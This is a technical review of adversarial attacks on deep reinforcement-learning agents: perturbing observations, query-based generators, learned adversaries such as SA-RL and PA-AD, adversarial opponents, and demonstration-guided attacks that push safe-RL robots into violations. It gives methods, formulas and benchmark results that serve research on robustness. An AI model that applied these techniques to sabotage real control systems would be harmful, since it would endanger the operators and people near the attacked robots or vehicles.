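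The experiments covered six games and agents trained with four algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and the related ACKTR). In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's reward from 10,000 to zero. The Breakout DQN agent's reward fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of a normal game. The PPO agent's reward also dropped sharply, with 27 frames attacked.

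Searching six frames takes at most 2,400 queries, plus one query per frame to measure confidence, far fewer than the 14,112 that finite differences need for a single image. However, such an attack is easier in Breakout because the player loses one of five lives with each missed ball, so a few mistakes can end the game. The attack changes few pixels, but it can set them to any brightness, so the changes are not small under the L∞ limits of the TORCS test. The researchers did not compare their search with choosing pixels at random.

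Starting the search from the perturbation used on the previous attacked frame made it much faster, and sometimes the old perturbation worked unchanged. As in TORCS, the similarity between neighbouring frames saves queries. But these attacks succeed with any change of action. An attacker who needs a different specific action in each frame may be able to reuse fewer perturbations.

### The cost of training a generator

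An attacker could also use queries instead of the victim's weights in the 2018 generator attack. Once the attacker has estimated the victim's gradient with respect to all 28,224 input numbers, they can backpropagate it through the generator, whose weights they know, so they don't need a separate query for each of those weights.

Researchers have trained generators this way to steal image classifiers. In *MAZE* (2020), the attacker estimates the gradient at the generator's output and then backpropagates through the generator. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) trains a generator to produce images on which the victim and a copy disagree, and estimates the gradient from a chosen number of random directions. This can take far fewer queries than testing every pixel, because the attacker moves all the inputs at once along a random direction and measures the slope with two queries. According to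 *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), AutoZOOM, an attack of this type, reduces the queries per step from 2d to 2 without losing much accuracy.

No published experiment appears to have trained the 2018 generator with estimated gradients, but a rough calculation shows the scale of the task. Assume 1 million updates with 32 observations each, and a victim that answers 1,000 queries per second. Both figures are assumptions, and the costs in the table follow from them by arithmetic:

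| Method of estimating the slopes | Queries per observation | Total queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences on every number | 56,448 | 1.8 trillion | 57 years |
| Adaptive sampling, at the cost of 100 rounds in TORCS | 5,926 | 190 billion | 6 years |
| 100 random directions | 200 | 6.4 billion | 74 days |
| 1 random direction | 2 | 64 million | 18 hours |

The estimate in the second row may be too low, since the TORCS figure comes from an image with 7,056 pixel positions. Training also needs the victim's scores for each altered observation and the one that follows it, which adds another 64 million queries whichever method the attacker uses. An attacker with an executable copy of the victim could run many queries in parallel. At 100,000 queries per second, the 57 years would shrink to about seven months.

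The estimates that use the fewest queries are also very noisy. A random direction in 28,224 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 1/168, or 0.006. Using 100 directions raises the cosine to about 0.06. The errors partly cancel out over many updates, but training would probably need smaller steps and many more of them, so the last two rows understate the number of queries needed.

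In a short test, attacking the frames directly would take fewer queries than training a generator. An attacker could use a separate planner to choose each action, as in the 2018 FGSM baseline, and estimate the gradient needed to make the agent take it. With full finite differences, a test of 40,000 frames would then take about 2.3 billion queries. But while a generator can be trained in advance, the direct attack would have to complete 56,448 queries before each move. Against an agent that makes ten decisions per second, that is more than half a million queries per second.

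Later work on stealing classifiers reduces the number of queries. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that the gradient estimates in *Data-Free Model Extraction* require many queries and that the method works less well when the victim returns only a label. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) describes IDEAL, a later method that trains the generator with the copy's predictions and needs far fewer queries because it never estimates the victim's gradient. An attacker on an agent could likewise use queries to train a surrogate and compute the generator's gradients from the surrogate. This would save queries, but the attack would again depend on transfer, unless the attacker trained the generator from the victim's returns alone.

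## Training the attacker with the victim as part of its environment

An attacker can learn by trial and error, as the victim did, how to perturb the victim's observations. It runs the victim on altered observations and repeats the alterations that produce the results it wants. It needs neither the victim's gradients nor a surrogate model, but it must be able to run the victim repeatedly during training.

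### The attacker's decision process

Suppose the environment is in the true state s. The attacker picks an altered observation ŝ from the permitted set B(s), and the victim, which sees only ŝ, takes action a with probability π(a | ŝ). The environment then moves from s to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The attacker can average over the actions the victim might take, which gives the probability of each next state for each choice of ŝ:

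P_A(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a).

The victim is now part of the transition rule. If the attacker wants to lower the victim's score, its expected reward for the step is

r_A(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · r(s, a).

For any other goal, the attacker replaces −r with a different adversarial reward. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) suggest rewarding the attacker for bringing the system into certain states, or for the energy the victim spends.

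These two formulas, together with the states and the discount factor γ, define an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent and its action is the altered observation. Russo and Proutiere derived this in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues proved a version in 2020 that penalises any observation outside B(s) so heavily that the attacker never chooses one. When the number of states is finite, a best attack exists, and the attacker needs to know only the current true state to use it.

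The derivation assumes that the victim's weights stay fixed, since P_A would otherwise change during the attack. It also assumes that the victim's action depends only on its current observation. If the action also depends on earlier observations, the attacker has to keep track of how it altered them.

### An icy road

A car drives on a road with a clear stretch and an icy one. On the clear stretch, driving fast earns 2 points and takes the car to the ice, while driving slowly earns 1 point and keeps it on the clear stretch. On the ice, driving fast loses 10 points and driving slowly earns nothing. Either way, the car then returns to the clear stretch. The victim, which controls the car, drives fast 90% of the time when it sees a clear road and 10% of the time when it sees ice. The attacker can show the victim a picture of either stretch at any time.

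| True road | Picture shown | Chance of driving fast | Victim's expected reward | Chance that ice comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Clear | Ice | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Ice | Ice | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ice | Clear | 0.9 | −9 | 0 |

An attacker who considers one step at a time would always show the wrong picture, because that gives the lower reward on both stretches. The best attack is different. Let V be the attacker's expected return from the clear stretch and W its return from the ice, with γ = 0.9. If it shows the truth on the clear stretch and the wrong picture on the ice, then

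V = −1.9 + 0.9 · (0.9W + 0.1V) and W = 9 + 0.9V,

which gives V = 5.39/0.181, or about 29.8. The victim's return is the negative of this. The four possible attacks compare as follows, starting from the clear stretch:

| Where the attacker shows the wrong picture | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6.0 |
| On both stretches | 2.7 |
| Only on the ice | −29.8 |
| Only on the clear stretch | 9.3 |

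The best attacker lets the car drive fast on the clear road because that brings it to the ice sooner. Fooling the car only on the clear stretch helps the car, because it then rarely reaches the ice. That would be the best attack if the attacker instead earned 1 point whenever the car drove slowly. The attacker should then always show ice, which earns it 0.9 per step and a return of 9 out of a possible 10.

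The attacker can learn without knowing these probabilities in advance, by keeping an estimate of the return for each picture on each stretch and correcting the estimates as it goes. Suppose they all start at zero, and the first time the attacker shows the car a clear road on the icy stretch, the car speeds and loses 10 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q-learning raises that estimate from 0 to 0.1 × 10, or 1. This update uses the true state, the picture shown, the reward and the next state, but nothing from inside the victim.

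### Why the victim's weights drop out

A table is enough for two stretches of road, but a game screen calls for a perturbation generator. The same argument still works. Let ν_φ(ŝ | s) be the probability that a generator with weights φ chooses ŝ in state s. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of its first state multiplied by ν_φ(ŝ | s) · P_A(s′ | s, ŝ) for every step. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the ν_φ terms in that sum depend on φ. If R is the attacker's total reward for the episode, the gradient of its expected value is therefore

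∂E[R]/∂φ = E[ R · Σₜ ∂ ln ν_φ(ŝₜ | sₜ)/∂φ ].

The victim's weights enter through P_A, which drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on φ. Training the 2018 generator required the derivative of the victim's score with respect to every input value, because the chain rule passed through the victim, whereas here the attacker learns about the victim only through R.

This works only if the generator chooses partly at random. Suppose it can only brighten or darken one pixel, and brightens it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). With respect to φ, the derivative of ln p is 1 − p, and the derivative of ln(1 − p) is −p. If φ = 0, both choices have a probability of 0.5. If brightening earns 1 point and darkening earns none, multiplying each reward by its derivative gives 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.25, which is positive, so the attacker should raise φ to brighten more often, and it can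 calculate this without the victim's gradient.

### Small control tasks and a four-number version of Pong

Russo and Proutiere trained attackers for five tasks. In four of them, the victim reads a few numbers, such as the position and speed of a car. They trained the attackers for these four tasks with DDPG and added a fixed last layer that shrinks any perturbation exceeding the budget. They compared the results with a method that uses the victim's gradient to push the victim toward the action with the lowest Q-value.

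They trained each attacker against one victim and then also tested it on other victims trained for the same task. This makes the experiment a small test of transfer as well. The table gives the share of the victim's reward that each attack removed at ε = 0.05:

| Task | Learned attack, on the victim it trained with | Learned attack, average over victims | Gradient attack, average over victims |
|---|---|---|---|
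| MountainCar, DQN victims | 49.9% | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| CartPole, DQN victims | 16.5% | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| MountainCar with continuous actions | 10.4% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| LunarLander with continuous actions | 17.9% | 11.8% | None |

(The paper does not label the 28.5% as an average, but it fits the averaged curve in the main results.)

The learned attacks did more damage than the gradient attack in every task. Russo and Proutiere conclude that the learned attacks generalise well to other victims, and they did in CartPole and the continuous version of MountainCar. The average for ordinary MountainCar, however, includes the victim used in training. If the three victims count equally, the attack lowered the other two victims' performance by only about 18%, hardly more than the gradient attack did. An attack learned on one victim can therefore work much better on that victim than on others, as happened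 with Baluja and Fischer's generators for classifiers.

The paper says its attack needs no access to the victim's policy, but it also describes a variant of DDPG whose update uses the victim's gradient. The Pong experiment clearly did not need that gradient, because it trained the attacker with DQN. A filter reduced each screen to four numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball. In each frame, the attacker could shift one of these numbers by one pixel in either direction, for example by drawing a paddle slightly too high, so it had only eight possible shifts. After the attacker had trained for 500 episodes, the victim's score fell from the maximum to close to the minimum.

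This attack needs a person to decide which features matter and a way to redraw the screen after changing them. Both are easy in Pong. For a street scene from a car's camera, a short list of numeric features would leave out most of what the victim reacts to.

### A learned adversary for simulated robots

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the same decision process to four simulated robots. Its training loop is simple:

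1. The adversary network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attack clips the perturbation to the L∞ budget and adds it to the state.
3. The victim acts on the altered state, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker stores the true state, the perturbation, −r and the next state.
5. After each batch, PPO updates the adversary's weights.

The comparison included random noise and a transfer attack, as well as attacks that use the victim's weights. One of these, maximal action difference (MAD), changes the victim's action as much as possible in each state. The transfer attack was the same MAD attack run on an imitator, which had the victim's network structure and had learned from 100 recorded episodes. Robust Sarsa first trains its own estimate of the victim's Q-values and then perturbs states to lower that estimate. These are the average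 returns of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | Random noise | MAD on an imitator | MAD with the victim's weights | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
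| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The two MAD columns show how much weaker the attack was when it relied on transfer. The transferred attack was no weaker on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but much weaker on Ant, and on Hopper it did no more damage than random noise. Returns varied a lot between episodes, so the small differences mean little.

The learned adversary did more damage than every other attack on all four robots, although it never used the victim's weights. Planning ahead seems to have helped more here than gradient access, since MAD uses gradients but considers only one state at a time. Robust Sarsa made HalfCheetah and Ant fail and collect a little reward, while the learned adversary made their returns negative by getting them to run in the wrong direction. Running backwards takes a long series of coordinated actions, which an attacker that merely disrupts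 the robot is unlikely to produce.

The comparison favours the learned adversary in one respect, because the researchers trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each agent and reported the lowest return, whereas for Robust Sarsa they reported the lowest from 30. A real attacker could also train many adversaries and keep the best, but would have to interact with the victim to train each one.

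PPO agents trained to keep their actions steady under small changes to the input resisted better, still earning rewards between 1,076 and 3,028 against the learned adversary. When the victim was a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations, the researchers gave the adversary a recurrent network too. Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary to some of these agents.

In a small grid world, the researchers also attacked an agent that had no neural network and followed the best route from a table. The attacker could report the agent's position as one of the neighbouring cells, and it repeatedly steered the agent into a trap this way. The weakness lay in the route itself, because a move that is correct for the reported position can be bad for the real one. This suggests that the same false reports could work against two agents that behave identically, even if their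 networks differ and their gradients are not similar. However, the paper did not test its adversaries on other victims.

### When a good attack is quick to learn

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the decision process to attackers who can also change the environment's state or the victim's action or reward. They split each time step into four smaller ones, with one kind of attack in each, and used a discount factor of γ^(1/4) for each small step so that the value of future rewards stayed the same.

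They proved that an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute a best attack in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who knows neither can learn a best attack from a polynomial number of samples. The result requires that the environment's rewards take finitely many values or that the attacker doesn't change them, as in an observation attack. The attacker must also see the interaction, including the true states, and the victim's policy must stay fixed.

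The attacker's reward can be any function of the state and the victim's action and reward. To make the victim copy a target policy, the attacker gives itself a reward of 1 whenever the victim takes the target's action and 0 otherwise. The theorem also covers this goal, which Huang and colleagues' transfer experiments did not test. However, the best attack is only the best within the budget, so it may achieve very little if the permitted changes rarely alter the victim's actions.

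A polynomial bound on an algorithm's effort is useless in practice for image inputs, because the size of the problem includes the number of possible states and observations. A stack of four frames with 28,224 pixels in total and 256 grey levels has 256^28,224 possible values, a number with about 68,000 digits.

The paper also proves a result for large problems in which both the environment and the victim's policy are linear in a set of known features. The attacker's problem is then linear too, and needs at most one more feature than the larger of those two feature sets. This result requires splitting the time step, because the transition rule in the one-step version multiplies the victim's policy by the environment's rule, and the product of two linear functions is not linear. A deep policy network generally doesn't meet this linearity condition, so the theorem does not cover the agents in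 Atari experiments.

McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid in which the victim tries to reach a corner and loses 20 points for every cell of lava it enters. The victim scored 3 without an attack and −100 when an attacker could falsify the victim's position in two areas of the grid. The attacker's only goal in this test was to harm the victim, so the option of choosing a target policy is supported by a proof but was not tested.

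### The cost of searching a whole screen

An attacker that learns from rewards gets one reward per step, but it must choose 28,224 numbers to perturb a stack of Atari frames. Suppose it randomly brightens or darkens every pixel, and each pixel raises or lowers the reward by the same small amount c. The attacker can estimate one pixel's effect by comparing the steps in which that pixel was brighter with those in which it was darker. But the other pixels also change at random, and their combined effect varies by about 168c. Averaging over N steps reduces this noise to 168c/√N, so it takes about 28,000 steps to reduce the noise to the size of one pixel's effect. For Hopper, which has 11 inputs, the same calculation gives 11 steps.

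This is a simplified model. A convolutional generator can apply what it learns about one part of the screen to other parts, and the attacker doesn't need to know every pixel's effect. But real rewards often arrive many steps after the perturbation that caused them, and the best perturbation depends on the frame.

The adversary also has to interact with the victim during training. The paper on the learned adversary doesn't specify how long each adversary trained. If each needed 2 million steps, as the Hopper agent did, training 100 would take 200 million. Someone with a copy of the victim and a simulator can run these steps quickly and in private. On a live robot that makes ten decisions a second, they would take about 231 days, and the owner would see the robot fail repeatedly during that time.

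Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, considers such access unrealistic because attackers generally can't use the training environment. Wang proposes a greedy attack that tries to minimise the victim's return without interacting with the environment, and reports that it lowered Atari agents' returns more than existing attacks did. The objection is fair for a system that its owner keeps private, but weaker for a product on sale, which an attacker can buy and test at home.

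### Bringing the victim's gradients back

Two altered screens that make the victim take the same action have the same consequences. Russo and Proutiere had already expressed this as an equation for victims that always take one definite action in response to an observation. If the attacker wants to minimise the victim's reward, the value of showing ŝ in state s is

Q_A(s, ŝ) = −Q(s, π(ŝ)),

where Q is the victim's expected return under the attack. An attacker therefore needs to learn only which action it should cause in each state. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so this is a far smaller problem than choosing 28,224 numbers. What remains is to find a perturbation that causes the action.

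Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, built an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) on this division of labour. One part, the director, learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take next. The other part, the actor, does not learn. It uses the victim's weights to search the budget for the altered state that gives the chosen action the greatest lead over all others:

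maximise π(â | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ), taken over all actions a other than â,

where â is the director's choice. On the icy road, the director would learn to ask for fast driving on both stretches, and the actor would work out what to show.

If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, such as away from the first action and toward the third. The actor then shifts them in that direction as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that this smaller search always includes one of the strongest possible attacks. For robots with continuous actions, the actor looks for the altered state that brings the victim's action closest to the director's choice.

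They compared PA-AD with the learned adversary, which they call SA-RL, and gave both the same number of training steps. These are the scores of DQN agents in six Atari games, averaged over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | L∞ budget | No attack | Random noise | Huang and colleagues' gradient attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
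| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |

SA-RL, which learned from rewards alone, did about as little damage as random noise in every game, so its training gained it almost nothing against image inputs. PA-AD, which had the same training plus the victim's gradients, made the Pong agent lose every point. PA-AD also did more damage than the one-step gradient attack, so planning still mattered. Its lead was small in Seaquest, where a version of the gradient attack with momentum cut the victim's score to 2,337.

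The budgets in this test were extremely small. A change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of a grey level, so an attacker could not make it by editing an ordinary 8-bit image and would need access to the pixel values after the software has scaled them. Finding a useful change this small is especially hard without gradients, because random exploration hardly affects the victim and so gives the attacker little to learn from. SA-RL's failure here does not show that it would fail with changes of several grey levels, like those Tretschk and colleagues allowed.

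On the simulated robots, the two attacks were much closer:

| Robot | Numbers observed | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL remained the stronger attack on HalfCheetah, and PA-AD had its largest lead on Ant, the robot with by far the most inputs. This fits the argument about the size of the search, although four robots are too few to confirm it. A robustly trained Ant agent still earned 3,765 against SA-RL but only 220 against PA-AD with the same budget, which shows that a search without gradients can miss much stronger attacks.

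Unlike the 2018 generator, PA-AD needs the victim's weights at every frame of the attack as well as in training. Sun and colleagues mention that the actor could use a surrogate and rely on transfer, but leave this outside the scope of their paper. Such an attack would rely less on transfer than a fully transferred generator. If the director still trained with the real victim, it could learn from the actor's failed perturbations to choose actions that the actor can reliably cause using the surrogate.

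Gradients can also help an attacker that doesn't need them. In MountainCar, Russo and Proutiere used the victim's gradient to choose some of the perturbations that the attacker tried during training. The victim's average score was −103.4 without an attack, −163.2 against an attacker trained without the victim's gradient and −173.6 against one trained with it. Russo and Proutiere warn that the benefit depends heavily on the settings.

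### An image generator that learns from rewards

Yu and Sun designed their attack, advRL-GAN, to avoid relying on transfer, which had failed in their own Pong tests. A network compresses the screen into a shorter list of numbers, the attacker adds a perturbation to that list rather than to the pixels, and a generator turns the result back into a screen. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real screens from altered ones, while the generator learns to produce screens that the discriminator classifies as real. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. Training uses REINFORCE, an algorithm based on the gradient formula above, and takes 800,000 steps, or about 22 hours of play at ten decisions a second.

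The 2021 paper on advRL-GAN describes it as the first attack to use reinforcement learning against a deep reinforcement-learning agent, but Russo and Proutiere's preprint on such an attack appeared in 2019. The results of advRL-GAN on images are more distinctive, though its large advantage over transferred attacks was confined to Pong. In the other two games, the victim's scores under advRL-GAN were close to those under the best transferred attack, at 38.2 against 44.4 in Breakout and 1,767 against 1,890 in Chopper Command.

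The perturbations were also smaller on average. In Pong, the mean change per pixel was 0.000155, about a twentieth of the largest FGSM perturbation in the test. But advRL-GAN concentrated its changes around the victim's paddle, and it limits their total size rather than the change to any single pixel. The comparison might be quite different under an L∞ budget.

The attacker needs more from the victim than its rewards. One part of the loss uses the action that the victim scores lowest in each unaltered frame. To identify that action, the attacker would need all the victim's action scores, or at least their order, because the victim's behavior shows only its highest-scoring action. Yu and Sun stress that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. In their printed formula, this part of the loss contains the attacker's own output and no gradient of the victim, so it is unclear how it would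 lead the victim to take its lowest-scoring action. A loss that directly encouraged that action would use the victim's action probabilities, and backpropagating through those would require the weights.

In Pong, the attack stopped working when the researchers removed this part of the loss, and the victim's score rose by 32.6 points, to about 20.5. Removing either the term that keeps the compressed numbers close to a normal distribution or the term that limits the total change had nearly the same effect. The limit on total change only restricts the attacker, so removing it should not weaken a well-trained attack. A more likely explanation is that training succeeds with some settings and fails with others, but the paper reports too few runs to judge how often.

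### Demonstrations in place of a reward

The learned attacks on neural-network victims described above were all tested only with a low score as the goal. In principle, changing the goal requires only a new reward, but a reward can be hard to write. Counting how often a ball hits the middle of a line, as Tretschk and colleagues did, is easy, but expressing a driving style as a formula is much harder.

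An attacker that can demonstrate the behaviour it wants from the victim can learn a reward from the demonstrations. In a common method of imitation learning, a discriminator estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrations, and the learner's reward for each step is, for example, −ln(1 − D). The reward is 0.69 when D = 0.5 and 0.11 when D = 0.1. Using this reward as r_A in the attacker's decision process would train the generator to make the victim act like the demonstrator, without requiring any derivative of the victim's output.

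The behaviour imitation attack (BIA) of Yamabe and colleagues pursues this kind of goal. The attacker must involve the victim in training and also produce the demonstrations, which for a robot may mean training another agent or recording a person at the controls. Demonstrations can't add abilities to the victim, so if no permitted perturbation produces the demonstrated movement, the attacker can only approximate it.

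### Attacking as an opponent

All these attackers have to alter the victim's inputs, both in training and in use. An attacker that shares an environment with the victim can avoid this. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained an attacker to control one simulated humanoid robot in two-player games against a victim whose policy stayed fixed. The victim is still part of the transition rule in the attacker's decision process, but the attacker now acts by moving its own body. The victim receives accurate observations of its opponent.

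The victims had trained by playing against copies of themselves, which should have prepared them for capable opponents. The adversarial policies still beat them reliably, with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Activity in the victims' networks also differed substantially from what normal opponents produced. This suggests that the attackers won by showing the victims behavior they had not learned to handle, rather than by playing well.

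These attacks were more successful in environments with more dimensions, whereas SA-RL's difficulties grew with the size of the observation. The two findings are compatible because an opponent controls a limited number of joints however much the victim observes. A larger observation therefore gives the opponent more ways to confuse the victim without enlarging its own search. However, the opponent must be able to act in the victim's environment and play enough matches against the victim to learn from, and it can influence what the victim observes only through physically possible movements.

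## Attacks built without querying the victim

Two papers study attackers that cannot run the victim while preparing the attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has recordings of a robot's states and actions while it behaves safely. The attacker in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) has even less information, because it sees a team of agents' observations but not their actions.

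### Learning a safety rule from safe behaviour

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent is scored on both reward, which measures progress on the task, and cost, which counts breaches of a safety rule. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest reward whose average cost stays under a limit. A robot might earn reward for distance covered and incur a cost for every step it spends above a speed limit. An attack on such an agent succeeds if it raises the cost, whatever happens to the reward.

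An attack may raise the victim's reward while making its behaviour unsafe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that any policy that gets more reward than the best safe policy must break the safety limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. Their max-reward attack uses this to push the victim towards high-reward, unsafe behaviour, so an owner who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong. Their max-cost attack raises the victim's expected cost directly. Both attacks need the gradients of the victim's policy and of its critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost.

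The 2026 attacker has none of these networks and isn't given the safety rule, so it infers the rule by inverse constrained reinforcement learning. A learner practises the task under the current estimate of the rule, and a constraint network then revises the estimate by comparing the learner's behaviour with the recorded expert's. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. For example, if a robot never takes an obvious short cut, the short cut is probably forbidden.

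Many different rules fit the same recordings. Kim and colleagues warn that the method usually forbids everything the expert did not do, and they use demonstrations of several tasks to narrow down the possible rules. An attacker who relies on an overly strict rule may push the robot into states that are unusual but harmless.

The behaviour imitation attack also uses demonstrations, but of what the attacker wants the victim to do. The demonstrations here show what the victim normally does and so, indirectly, what it avoids.

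### From the rule to a perturbation

The learning procedure produces a constraint network c and a surrogate policy π̂, which is the trained learner. The attacker also trains a dynamics model f̂ on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. In the robot experiments, this model had a mean squared error of 0.00067 on held-out recordings. That is accurate, but those recordings presumably showed ordinary behaviour, and a successful attack makes the robot depart from it.

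An altered observation s̃ changes the surrogate's action a, the action changes the predicted next state s′, and the constraint network rates that state. By the chain rule, the effect of the observation on the predicted cost is

∂c/∂s̃ = ∂c/∂s′ · ∂f̂/∂a · ∂π̂/∂s̃.

Suppose a robot observes its own speed, the cost rises by 1 for each unit of speed, and each unit of throttle adds 0.1 to the speed. The surrogate opens the throttle by 2 units for each unit the reported speed falls. The cost therefore changes by 1 × 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 per unit of reported speed, so the attacker lowers the reported speed to raise the cost. Lowering it by the full budget of 0.1 would make the surrogate go 0.02 faster. A victim whose throttle responds a quarter as strongly would go 0.005 faster, and one whose throttle responds in the opposite direction would slow down.

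The first two factors describe the rule and the robot's body, so they would be the same for any victim doing this task. Only the third substitutes for knowledge of the victim. It replaces the victim's gradient, which was used to train the 2018 generator, so this attack relies on transfer at every step. Unlike the generator, the attack accounts only for the next state, not for a distant goal.

The formula in the paper's implementation notes also feeds the altered observation to the dynamics model, as if the robot were really in the reported state. In the example, raising the reported speed by 1 would then change the predicted speed by 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. The attacker would therefore raise the reported speed, but the victim would slow down. A false reading does not itself move the robot, so this part of the gradient measures an effect that the attack cannot cause. Costs rose in the experiments,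 so the extra effect may be harmless for these robots, or the code may differ from the formula.

### Costs on four simulated robots

The main experiments used a four-legged "ant" robot and a rolling ball, with two tasks each. The ant had to obey a speed limit in one task and stay on one side of a line in the other. The ball had to move forward between two boundaries under a speed limit in one task, and move in a circle without leaving a safe region in the other. The victims were PPO agents trained with an adjustable penalty for violating these constraints. For each task, the attacker had 100 recorded episodes and also trained its surrogate in the environment.

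There were four rival attacks: FGSM, the multi-step PGD, max-reward and max-cost. All of them used the victim's own networks. A further test kept the max-cost attack but replaced the true constraint with the learned one. These are the average costs per episode at a budget of 0.1 for the ants and 0.2 for the balls:

| Task | No attack | Max-cost, true constraint | Max-cost, learned constraint | Demonstration-guided attack |
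|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.8 | Above 65 |
| Ant, position limit | 77.9 | 82.9 | 47.3 | About 500 |
| Ball, running | 146.0 | 171.3 | 156.4 | About 180 |
| Ball, circling | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | About 70 |

On the ants, the demonstration-guided attack did far more damage than any of the four other attacks, which all stayed below 40 in the speed task and below 150 in the position task. With the running ball, it did about as well as max-cost.

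The paper also gives violation rates for the two versions of max-cost, one using the true constraint and the other a learned one, but some of these rates are misleading. Both versions had a rate of 100% at every budget for the running ball and for the ant with a speed limit. But without an attack, the running ball already had a cost of 146 in every episode, and the ant's average cost of 23.6 was already over its limit of 20. For the ant with a position limit, the rates were 64% to 66% with the true constraint and 50% to 66% with the learned one, but the average costs were close to or below the normal 77.9. Liu and colleagues measure an attack's effectiveness by how much it adds to the victim's normal cost, and most of these attacks added very little.

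The circling ball is the clearest test because it incurred no cost without an attack, so any cost under attack must come from the attack. At a budget of 0.3, the violation rate under the max-cost attack was 6.0% with the true constraint and 0.7% with the learned one. The demonstration-guided attack reached a cost of about 70 at the smaller budget of 0.2.

An October 2026 revision of the paper added a driving task and tested each victim at three budgets, giving 15 combinations of victim and budget. The attack beat every rival with the same access in 12 combinations, and in 7 of those it also beat the attacks that used the victim's critics.

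The paper also estimates how steeply the learned constraint can change with the state, and uses this to derive an upper bound on the cost of an attacked episode. For the ant with a speed limit, four such bounds ranged from 179 to 238, and the observed costs ranged from 42 to 141. The proof treats the perturbation's effect on the victim's action as roughly zero, although the attack works only by changing that action. The paper proposes using the bound to choose a budget that will produce a desired cost, but an upper bound can only rule out budgets that are too small, not guarantee that a larger one will be enough.

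### How much depends on the surrogate

Every perturbation passes through the surrogate's gradient, so one would expect the attack to work best where the surrogate resembles the victim. In two of the four tasks it did not resemble it at all:

| Task | Victim's reward | Surrogate's reward | Victim's cost | Surrogate's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,398 | 1,342 | 23.6 | 22.7 |
| Ant, position limit | 2,066 | 2,068 | 77.9 | 61.4 |
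| Ball, running | 1,369 | 5,019 | 146.0 | 240.5 |
| Ball, circling | 92 | 534 | 0.0 | 118.0 |

The surrogates' rewards were comparable to the victims' only for the ants, although the paper calls the rewards comparable overall. The surrogate balls earned about four and six times as much as the victims and broke the rule far more often. They behaved like the tempting, unsafe policies in Liu and colleagues' argument, and the learned rule evidently failed to prevent this.

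The attack's largest lead over its rivals was on the ant with a position limit, where the surrogate's scores were very close to the victim's. It had no clear lead on the running ball, where the scores were far apart. This is consistent with the effect depending on transfer, but the circling ball is an exception, because the attack took the victim from no violations to many even though the surrogate was a poor copy. A surrogate that scores differently may still respond to small changes in the observation in the same direction as the victim. The perturbation in this task may also have depended more on the constraint and the dynamics model than on the surrogate, especially if the code includes the extra effect in the printed formula.

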